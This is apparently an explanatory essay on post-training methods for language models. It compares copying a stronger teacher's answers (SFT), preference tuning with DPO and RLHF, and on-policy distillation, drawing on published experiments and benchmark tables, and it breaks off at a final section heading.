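Sharma and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. They trained one policy (a set of probabilities over the answers) on 500,000 of the teacher's answers. They tuned another using a reward model fitted to 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labelled by the true reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference-tuned policy did better than the student but much worse than the policy that copied the teacher. Although the labels were perfect, the pairs contained no answers good enough to reinforce. The researchers add that preference tuning could do better than copying if the student sometimes gave answers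 above the 80th percentile.

A shortage of good answers could explain the main comparison, in which the labelled pairs held answers from GPT-3.5 and the student but none from GPT-4. It can't explain why DPO added so little when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, because every pair in those runs included a GPT-4 answer. Perhaps the students were already close to what their base models could do, or perhaps DPO made poor use of answers that the students would rarely have written themselves.

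Real students may also be better placed to improve than the one in the simulation. GPT-4 preferred a single answer from Cui and colleagues' student, before PPO, to Davinci003's 76.5% of the time. When they sampled 16 answers and kept the one their reward model scored highest, the figure rose to 91.5%. By GPT-4's standard, then, the student could already write much better answers than it usually did. A method that samples many answers per prompt from such a student has plenty to reinforce, whereas Sharma and colleagues took only one.

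### The base model matters more than the pairs

Llama 7B's gain may have been small because its preference pairs were poor or because the model was slow to learn from them. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Both models had already undergone SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

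| Preference pairs used for DPO | Llama 7B as student | Mistral 7B as student |
|---|---|---|
| With Llama 7B's answers | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| With Mistral 7B's answers | 47.6% | 71.1% |

Both students scored 2.6 points higher when trained on Mistral's pairs, a gap not much larger than the statistical error. Switching the base model changed the score by 23.5 points. Mistral also gained much more from its training. In a related run, DPO raised its SFT score by 14.4 points.

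The elicitation explanation fits these figures well. If training mainly brings out abilities a base model already has, a better base model should gain more from the same labels. But the swap probably changed less of the data than it sounds. If the researchers built these pairs in their usual way, one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5 in both datasets, so only the other answer changed.

### How far the result reaches

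All the main runs used DPO on pairs that were fixed before training, so the critic never rated the new answers that the student learned to write. Because feedback on such answers is the main attraction of reinforcement learning, Sharma and colleagues also tried PPO with Mistral 7B. They fitted a reward model to the same pairs, and it predicted GPT-4's choice in 84% of held-out cases. Across five settings, PPO changed the win rate by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, compared with gains of 14.4 points from DPO and about 20 from SFT on GPT-4's answers.

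PPO did poorly here, but the researchers suspect that their limited computing budget was to blame. They trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward model may also have been a problem. It was trained on pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one student answer, so if GPT-4 usually preferred GPT-3.5's, the reward model could have predicted most choices by recognising which model wrote each answer. PPO would then have rewarded the student for sounding like GPT-3.5. A PPO run with more computing power might give quite different results.

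The researchers also tuned SFT more thoroughly than DPO. They tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 for all models. The DPO runs started from the best SFT version, so they got some of the benefit of the SFT tuning. But as the worked example shows, the choice of $\beta$ can determine whether preference tuning or copying performs better.

Using GPT-4 as the evaluator also limits the comparison. GPT-4 had one or two other roles as well, which may have helped both copying and preference tuning, and the main experiment included no human ratings to show which benefited more.

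### Copying style without ability

Human raters might also have overrated the students. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from other public sources. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated some 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better.

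Tests of knowledge gave different results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT itself scored 31%.

| Base model | Before training | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

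Copying ChatGPT's conversations made both students worse at factual questions and did not improve their results on tests of general knowledge and programming. They did learn its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model without this training did so 13% of the time, and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a student explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an introduction, a neat list and a summary, as ChatGPT had done, but nearly every claim was false. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trend as theirs.

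Copying a stronger model's answers can transfer a specific ability when the training data focuses on it. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions closed about a third of the gap between LLaMA 7B and ChatGPT on that benchmark, and nearly two thirds for LLaMA 13B. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that broadly matching ChatGPT by imitation would need an enormous and varied dataset, and that a better base model helps much more than additional imitation data.

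Copying a more knowledgeable teacher may also do harm. Suppose the teacher correctly states the year of an obscure battle that never came up in the student's pretraining. SFT raises the probability of that year, and the student can memorise it, but over thousands of such examples it may also learn to produce a plausible date whenever someone asks for one. In preference tuning, a critic could reject the student's invented dates if it recognised them as wrong. Preference tuning might therefore produce a more honest student than copying, and a chat test such as AlpacaEval could easily miss the difference.

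Otherwise, preference tuning has much the same limits as copying. PPO raised the UltraFeedback student's chat scores by 16.8 points, but its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%. Cui and colleagues note that this matches earlier experience with RLHF, which makes answers more appealing but has little effect on capability. So the tie between copying and preference tuning on AlpacaEval may reflect similar gains in style, tone and attention to the request. Those gains are useful, and they are what the elicitation explanation predicts from a small amount of training on a fixed base model.

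### People judge better than they write

Sharma and colleagues don't extend their result to human feedback, because people often recognise a good answer that they couldn't or wouldn't write themselves.

In the worked example, whether copying beats preference labels depends on who can write the demonstrations. Suppose the student's starting probabilities, which give an average reward of 0.51, come from SFT on demonstrations that contractors wrote in a hurry. The same contractors can still rank answers correctly, and with $\beta = 1$ their labels raise the average to 1.20. No one on the project can write answers that would do better. If GPT-4 then becomes available, with its average of 2.15, copying its answers does better than using the labels, which still give 1.20.

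In experiments by Lee and colleagues, human judgement helped a student write better Reddit summaries than the human-written ones. Language models may differ from humans here, since Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that these models are often better at producing an answer than at judging one. This doesn't contradict the finding by Swamy and colleagues that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, because they studied what a small model learns most easily from a limited set of labels. A developer with access to GPT-4 needs to know how well GPT-4 already does each task, and it can be excellent at writing answers but mediocre at judging them.

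It remains a conjecture that RLHF beats SFT because human demonstrations are poor. To test this, a developer could pay one group of experts to spend a thousand hours writing careful answers and a similar group to spend the same time ranking answers, then train a student model on each set of data. If the conjecture is right, RLHF's lead should shrink as the writers get more time and know more about the subject.

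Copying also requires a teacher that already behaves as the developer wants. Gudibande and colleagues' student models produced less toxic text because they copied ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to avoid such text. Copying spared the student models' developers the work of preference tuning only because OpenAI had already done it.

### Newer teachers

GPT-4 was the strongest teacher available to these researchers, and current models are much stronger. Later experiments don't reproduce the 2024 study's design exactly, but several provide evidence about its conclusion.

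*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) comes fairly close to testing this question. In the basic method, a student writes prompts, answers them, grades the answers against its own criteria, and trains with DPO on its best and worst attempts. The researchers then gave one job at a time to a stronger model. Results changed little when the stronger model set the criteria and did the grading, probably because the student's best and worst attempts were already easy to tell apart. Using the stronger model's answers in the DPO pairs made the student worse, but SFT on its highest-scored answers slightly beat the basic method. As in 2024, the stronger model was more useful for supplying answers than for grading them, although scores were still used to choose which answers to copy.

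*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that SFT alone often raises preference scores meaningfully, and that DPO on fixed pairs often fails to beat a large model trained by SFT. It did not test copying from a strong teacher. In *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025), DPO lowered the reasoning scores of two 7-billion-parameter models that had first been trained on strong teachers' answers. The researchers built the preference pairs from answers to opposite versions of a question, which is unusual, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary chat training.

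Other recent results favour training on comparisons. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained models to reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from its final answer, using either SFT or DPO. Both methods used the same genuine reasoning as good examples, but DPO also used rejected examples. Students trained on the DPO model's reconstructions scored 2.4 to 16.7 points higher on five benchmarks. In *Ministral 3* (2026), students first learned to match a strong teacher's token probabilities, then went through DPO on fresh pairs of their own answers, ranked by a reward model. This aligned them with human preferences significantly better than either SFT alone or DPO on fixed pairs, which added little in the 2024 experiments.

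## What does preference tuning add once the teacher is strong?

Developers of open models now usually start with SFT on a strong model's answers, the step where training ended for Sharma and colleagues' best students. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that stronger models now supply better answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Two leading open models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, still improved with preference tuning after SFT on strong answers, so copying had not taught them everything they could learn. Experiments with deliberately mediocre answers suggest why.

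### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tests whether a student can improve by learning from comparisons between two answers that are both worse than its own. The researchers took UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr, and removed every answer from models ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public leaderboard. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the preferred answers or by DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.

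| Student | Before training | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Both students got worse when trained to copy the preferred answers, as one would expect from imitating a weaker model, but got slightly better when trained to prefer those answers over even weaker ones.

GPT-4 had labelled these pairs, so its judgement may explain the gain. The next experiment used no critic. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answered the same 50,000 prompts, and the researchers always marked the larger model's answer as preferred. They then trained the larger model on these pairs, so the preferred answers were no better than what it could already write. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point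 gain is small, but the contrast with the reversed labels suggests that it matters which answer is marked as preferred.

### Why the difference can point the right way

The DPO loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. A training step therefore moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x),$$

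while SFT on the preferred answer uses only the first term. A toy student shows what the second term does. Suppose the student gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot f(y)}$, where $f(y)$ is a list of the answer's features, and let $\bar f$ be the average features of the answers it currently writes. The two steps are then proportional to

$$\text{SFT: } f(y_w) - \bar f, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } f(y_w) - f(y_l).$$

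Suppose we describe each solution by its number of steps and its number of mistakes. The student averages five steps and one mistake. The preferred answer has three steps and two mistakes, and the rejected answer has two steps and four mistakes. SFT pushes the student by $(3,2)-(5,1) = (-2,+1)$, towards fewer steps and more mistakes. DPO pushes it by $(3,2)-(2,4) = (+1,-2)$, towards more steps and fewer mistakes, even though both answers are worse than the student's average.

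The two responses in any pair also differ in irrelevant ways, such as word choice. Over thousands of pairs, these accidental differences tend to cancel out, while consistent differences add up.

Geng and colleagues tested this with a feature they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer.

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
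| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

No answer in the fourth row's training data had more than three headings, yet the student made nearly every word a heading. It learned from the pairs that more headings are better, but no pair showed where to stop. With real answers, the developer has to set the limit, for example through the penalty $\beta$ or by ending training early.

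Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. The student and two teachers are each a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model's accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's initially improves it, on average, when

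$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n,$$

where $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points along the student's existing errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the left side is about 0.10. If the teachers' errors are random, then in 2,000 dimensions the right side is typically only about 0.01 in size. The researchers calculate that in more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

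AI judges make correlated mistakes, which shows that language models' errors are not random. Errors that both teachers make equally are harmless because they cancel out of the difference between the two. Problems arise when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse one does.

### Matching Tülu 3 without its critic

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from 2024. Its makers first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on data that included human-written and GPT-4o answers. They then had strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer about 271,000 prompts, had GPT-4o score the answers, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The scoring cost roughly $10,000.

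Geng and colleagues kept the SFT model and the prompts but replaced the answers and the critic. One small model generated all the preferred answers, and the next smaller model in its family generated all the rejected ones. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the preferred answers' model | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | – | 57.2 |
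| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, scored by GPT-4o | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, even though its preferred answers were clearly worse, with an average GPT-4o score of 3.98 out of 5 against the original's 4.44. The same recipe raised another model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, while the preference pairs its developers had used raised it to 54.8.

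The 63.4 is weaker evidence for learning from poor answers than it looks, because Qwen 2.5 3B was about as good as the student overall and far better at mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1, while the student scored 31.2 before DPO and 42.6 after. That gain could simply come from learning from a model that was better at mathematics. The first Qwen pair is a cleaner test, because Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose answers the student learned to prefer, was weaker than the student on nine of the 11 benchmarks. The student still improved on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored only 66.2.

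The researchers then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and used GPT-4o's scores to measure the quality gap in each. Larger gaps produced better students up to about 0.55 points, where the gains levelled off. Two datasets made the student worse than SFT alone. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that it taught the student to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own.

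SFT on the Qwen models' answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the student. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers produced a smaller gain than DPO with preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter model. This result is relevant to a developer who has finished SFT and is deciding what to do next. It doesn't show that DPO would beat SFT from the start, because the student had already learned from strong answers and may have had little left to gain from more of them.

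### What the DPO stage added in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

DPO on the original pairs raised Tülu 3 8B's average score by 5.8 points, but the gains were uneven. The model's score rose from 12.2 to 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH, and from 71.3 to 80.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Its score on BigBenchHard, a test of general reasoning, stayed at 69.2, and one coding score fell from 86.2 to 84.7.

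*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with the data and code for every stage. Its Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples, most of them with reasoning generated by two strong models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Further SFT on reasoning from another strong model, Qwen3 32B, made the student worse. The researchers concluded that the student was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation.

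They paired the same kind of Qwen3 32B answers with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one fiftieth the size, and treated the larger model's answers as preferred. They filtered the preferred answers for unsuitable topics and for text in which a model identified itself as another company's product. They did not filter the rejected answers, because a wrong answer can make the contrast more useful. They also did not use a critic to compare the answers. An earlier method did, but it needed answers from a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

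Reinforcement learning followed DPO. Its rewards came from programs that check mathematics, code and instruction following, and from a language model that scores chat answers. The researchers extended this stage from 750 steps to 2,300 for Olmo 3.1, shown in the last column.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
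| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Across all 17 reported scores, DPO added about 2.0 points on average, and the first reinforcement learning run added another 1.7. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO added about 2.2. The gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench are several times the usual variation between repeated evaluations, which is about half a point or less on tests of this kind. The researchers chose the DPO learning rate and dataset size using these same benchmarks, so the scores probably overstate its benefit a little. DPO also made instruction-following worse, and the longer reinforcement learning run erased the entire gain in chat.

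Olmo 3's gains in mathematics and programming go beyond the style and subtle preferences that Lambert mainly credits to preference tuning. The failed SFT run is more informative, because training the student to imitate Qwen3 32B hurt it, while training it to prefer that model's answers to a much weaker model's helped. The better-answers explanation doesn't predict this difference, since the good answers came from the same model in both cases.

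### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues found that reward-based training beats DPO on the same labels, which is another reason to expect more from comparisons than from imitation. The result is puzzling because they also prove that both methods produce the same final model if reward models and writing models can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum at each stage.

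In their explanation, DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For that sum to be right, the model has to judge each word by everything that might still follow it, whereas a reward model scores the finished answer. Suppose a summary must mention the poster's divorce. A reward model only has to check whether the divorce appears, but a model writing the summary has to decide at every word whether to mention it now and, if not, whether there will still be room later. If simple rules take less data to learn than complicated ones, the reward model will get more out of a limited set of labels. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among models whose answers score well under that simple rule.

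Freshly sampled answers probably didn't help just because there were more of them, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preference labels more accurately than models that had to score answers the way DPO does, which fits the idea that checking answers is easier to learn than producing them.

They also predicted that the advantage would vanish on tasks where checking is as hard as writing, and tried two:

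- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, planning ahead hardly matters. The reward-model stage added about one percentage point at most to the win rate of a student already trained by DPO.
- **Matching a reference summary.** The score counted words shared, in order, with a summary written by a person. A model that knows the reference well enough to check against it could simply write it out. The reward-model stage added nothing, although another pass of DPO still improved the score slightly.

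The second test is more convincing because the extra pass shows that there was still room to improve. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method. The argument also assumes that a good reward for summaries is simpler than a good summary writer. Swamy and colleagues didn't measure this directly, and their main evidence is that small reward models choose summaries as well as large ones. The advantage should disappear with unlimited labels, but in their experiments it stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points whatever share of the labels they used.

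Olmo 3's results fit this account only loosely. The first reinforcement learning run raised IFEval by 8.4 points. A program can check IFEval's instructions, such as a required word count, far more easily than a model can follow them. But the training prompts used some of the same types of instruction as the test, and the program's checks gave the student correct information it hadn't had before. The earlier gains from DPO can't come from easier checking, because DPO trained on fixed pairs without a reward model.

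### Why AI feedback added little in the 2024 study

Sharma and colleagues found almost no benefit from GPT-4's preference labels once GPT-4 had written the SFT answers. Their experiment differs from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes in several ways, but most of these differences don't explain why the results conflict.

The base model probably doesn't explain the different results, since Sharma and colleagues tried five model families in their 2024 study, and DPO after strong SFT helped Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and both sizes of Olmo 3. The benchmarks don't clearly explain them either. The 2024 study measured only chat quality, so it would have missed a gain in mathematics, but chat was also where DPO helped Tülu 3 and the larger Olmo 3 most. The amount of SFT seems to predict the opposite result. Olmo 3 had seen about 50 times as many demonstrations as the 2024 students, which should have left less for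 preference tuning to add, unless preference pairs become useful only after a model has learned what it can from imitation.

The way the pairs were built is a more likely explanation. Sharma and colleagues paired each GPT-4 answer with one from the student, and GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answer most of the time. In the toy model, DPO moves the student by $f(y_w) - f(y_l)$. If the rejected answers are typical of the student's writing, $f(y_l)$ averages to $\bar f$, and the DPO step points in the same direction as SFT on the teacher's answer. The comparison then teaches the student to write more like GPT-4, which SFT had already taught it.

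Swamy and colleagues prove a more general form of this result. They consider SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a fresh answer from the student as the rejected one. If the loss is linear, the rejected answers have no effect on the average update, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

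SPIN's average update is identical to SFT's when the loss is linear and the student's answers are sampled from its current version. The proof doesn't strictly cover Sharma and colleagues' runs, which used DPO's curved loss and student answers sampled before training. It also assumes that the demonstration always wins. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, GPT-4 probably preferred the student's answer more often, so its choices carried information that copying the teacher would have missed. DPO did help much more in those runs.

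In Olmo 3, another model wrote the rejected answers, so the pairs captured the difference between a very weak reasoner and a strong one, which is not the same as the difference between the student and its teacher. Repeating the 2024 study with GPT-4's answers still preferred but with rejected answers from a much weaker model would test this explanation. If DPO then improved on SFT, the original pairs were the problem; otherwise, the amount of SFT or the kind of task would be the more likely cause.

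### One decision for 265,000 pairs

After removing duplicate prompts, Geng and colleagues had about 265,000 pairs in each of their Tülu 3 datasets. They always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without having a person or AI judge any of the pairs. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs. When they used GPT-4o's labels instead, the student's average was 62.9 rather than 63.4, so judging the answers individually brought no overall benefit.

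That is strong evidence for the comparison explanation. The new-information explanation fits less well, because the student did just as well when model size alone determined every label. The elicitation explanation also gains support, because the student probably drew on abilities it already had when it outperformed both models that wrote its training answers.

The rule still relies on the outside knowledge that larger Qwen models usually give better answers, and the student got worse in experiments that reversed the labels. Qwen's developers had also trained these models to be helpful assistants, so the difference between two of them may already reflect what people like.

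Model size is also a poor guide to some qualities. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 71.1. After DPO on pairs that always preferred the larger model, the student's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. It also fell, to 79.1, with GPT-4o's labels on the original Tülu 3 pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts contributed to the drop. To protect a quality like jailbreak resistance, a developer has to know which of two models is better at it or have someone compare their answers.

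## Does it matter whether the student or the teacher writes the training answers?

Unlike imitation, RLHF teaches through comparisons, and its reinforcement learning stage trains the student on answers it has just written. DPO on fixed pairs also uses comparisons, but the student doesn't write new answers during training. Like RLHF, on-policy distillation trains the student on its own new answers, but it uses a teacher's token probabilities instead of preference labels and a reward model. Its strong results in mathematics and programming suggest that RLHF may owe some of its success to training on the student's own text, though there is less evidence from chat.

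### The mismatch in copying

SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy distillation, because someone other than the student wrote the text. Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

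A developer who has the teacher's text but not its probabilities can run ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the text. Averaged over many teacher-written answers, the SFT loss equals the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher‖student), plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimizes both.

In this formula the teacher wrote every $y_{<t}$, but in use the student has to continue its own text. A student trained on nearly faultless solutions has mostly learned to continue from correct steps. If it makes a mistake in the third line, its training data hardly covered that situation, and a second mistake becomes more likely. Lambert illustrates the problem with a result from imitation learning. If an imitator errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's path, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$. Feedback on the imitator's own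 path can reduce this to $\epsilon L$, so that doubling the length doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. He treats this as an analogy, since the proof counts discrete errors and language models learn whole probability distributions. If the analogy holds, the mismatch between training and use should hurt most in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, and less in a short chat reply.

### How on-policy distillation works

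1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. It writes nothing itself.
3. The training algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is now

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

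The student now writes $y$, and its distribution now comes first in the KL term, which makes this the reverse KL divergence. Reverse KL is large when the student writes something the teacher would almost never write, and small when the student merely leaves out some of what the teacher might write. The student therefore tends to settle on the teacher's most likely answers rather than cover the full range.

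In practice, developers often feed the method into existing reinforcement learning software, with this signal for each token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the signal is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative when it gives a lower one. For example, a student given the prompt "5 + 2 × 3" might wrongly answer "7 × 3 = 21", which we can treat as three tokens for simplicity.

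| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| × 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| = 21 | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

A reward for correct answers would mark the whole answer wrong without locating the error. Here almost all of the penalty falls on "7", where the student added before multiplying. The last token gets a small reward, since 7 × 3 is 21. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by Thinking Machines Lab, gives a real example in which a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the words that began the wrong approach, and the wrong final answer got none because it followed from everything before it.

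The signal from a single token is noisy. Suppose the student's only other possible first token is "2", which starts the multiplication, and that the student gives it a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.97. The signal is then −3.00 if the student writes "7" and +0.89 if it writes "2". The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.44, which is the negative of the reverse KL at that position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, in general, the sampled signal is an unbiased estimate of this average. Developers can avoid the noise by comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token, but this takes much more memory.

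### RLHF as distillation from an imaginary teacher

The derivation of DPO starts from $\pi^*$, the best solution to the RLHF objective. If we use $\pi^*$ as the teacher, add up the signal over a whole answer and multiply by $\beta$, the average for a prompt is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) - \beta\log Z(x).$$

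The last term doesn't depend on the student, and the rest is the RLHF objective, so RLHF is on-policy distillation from a teacher that exists only as a formula. Nobody can read token probabilities off that teacher, because the reward model scores only finished answers. Ordinary on-policy distillation uses a real model as the teacher, which can score every token.

The practical versions differ a little more than the algebra suggests. Thinking Machines Lab's version scores each token on its own, without counting its effect on later tokens, and this didn't harm their results. A student can also exploit a reward model's errors, whereas it can lower its reverse KL only by writing what the teacher would probably write, including the teacher's mistakes.

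### Mathematics and programming

Three methods in the experiments are easy to confuse because any two differ in more than one way, or in a different way from the next pair.

| Method | Who writes the training answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | Teacher | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | One score per answer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token |

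The best-known comparison of the last two is in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba's researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter student on teachers' answers, then continued training from that checkpoint in two ways, using only mathematics and programming prompts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not given |
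| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computation. A developer saves that computation only if it already has the teacher, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The student wrote the answers in both runs, so the result provides little evidence about who should write them. It shows how much more the student gains from a strong teacher's token-by-token feedback than from one score per answer.

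The researchers also measured the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged at 90.0% for AIME 2024 and 83.3% for AIME 2025. This fits the elicitation explanation, since the student became more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. Distillation raised the figures to 93.3% and 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that it expanded what the student could do. But each test has only 30 problems, so each increase amounts to one extra problem.

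An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab comes closer to testing who should write the answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from a strong reasoning model, after which it scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The researchers estimate from the trend in their SFT scores that SFT alone would have needed about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%. The estimate of 9 times assumes that the teacher's answers already exist.

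The SFT figure in that comparison is extrapolated, and the two methods used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT answers, while the token probabilities came from the finished Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student and worked slightly better in that role than the larger Qwen3-32B. So part of the advantage may come from a teacher better suited to the student, and part from the reverse KL loss.

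In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps. They suggest that reinforcement learning is mostly a search for a good strategy, which a student can then learn quickly. A student even came close to the teacher's score by training on answers to a single problem about a limit. It wrote 5,120 answers to that problem and received feedback on every token, so the training signal was not small.

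### Large models in 2026

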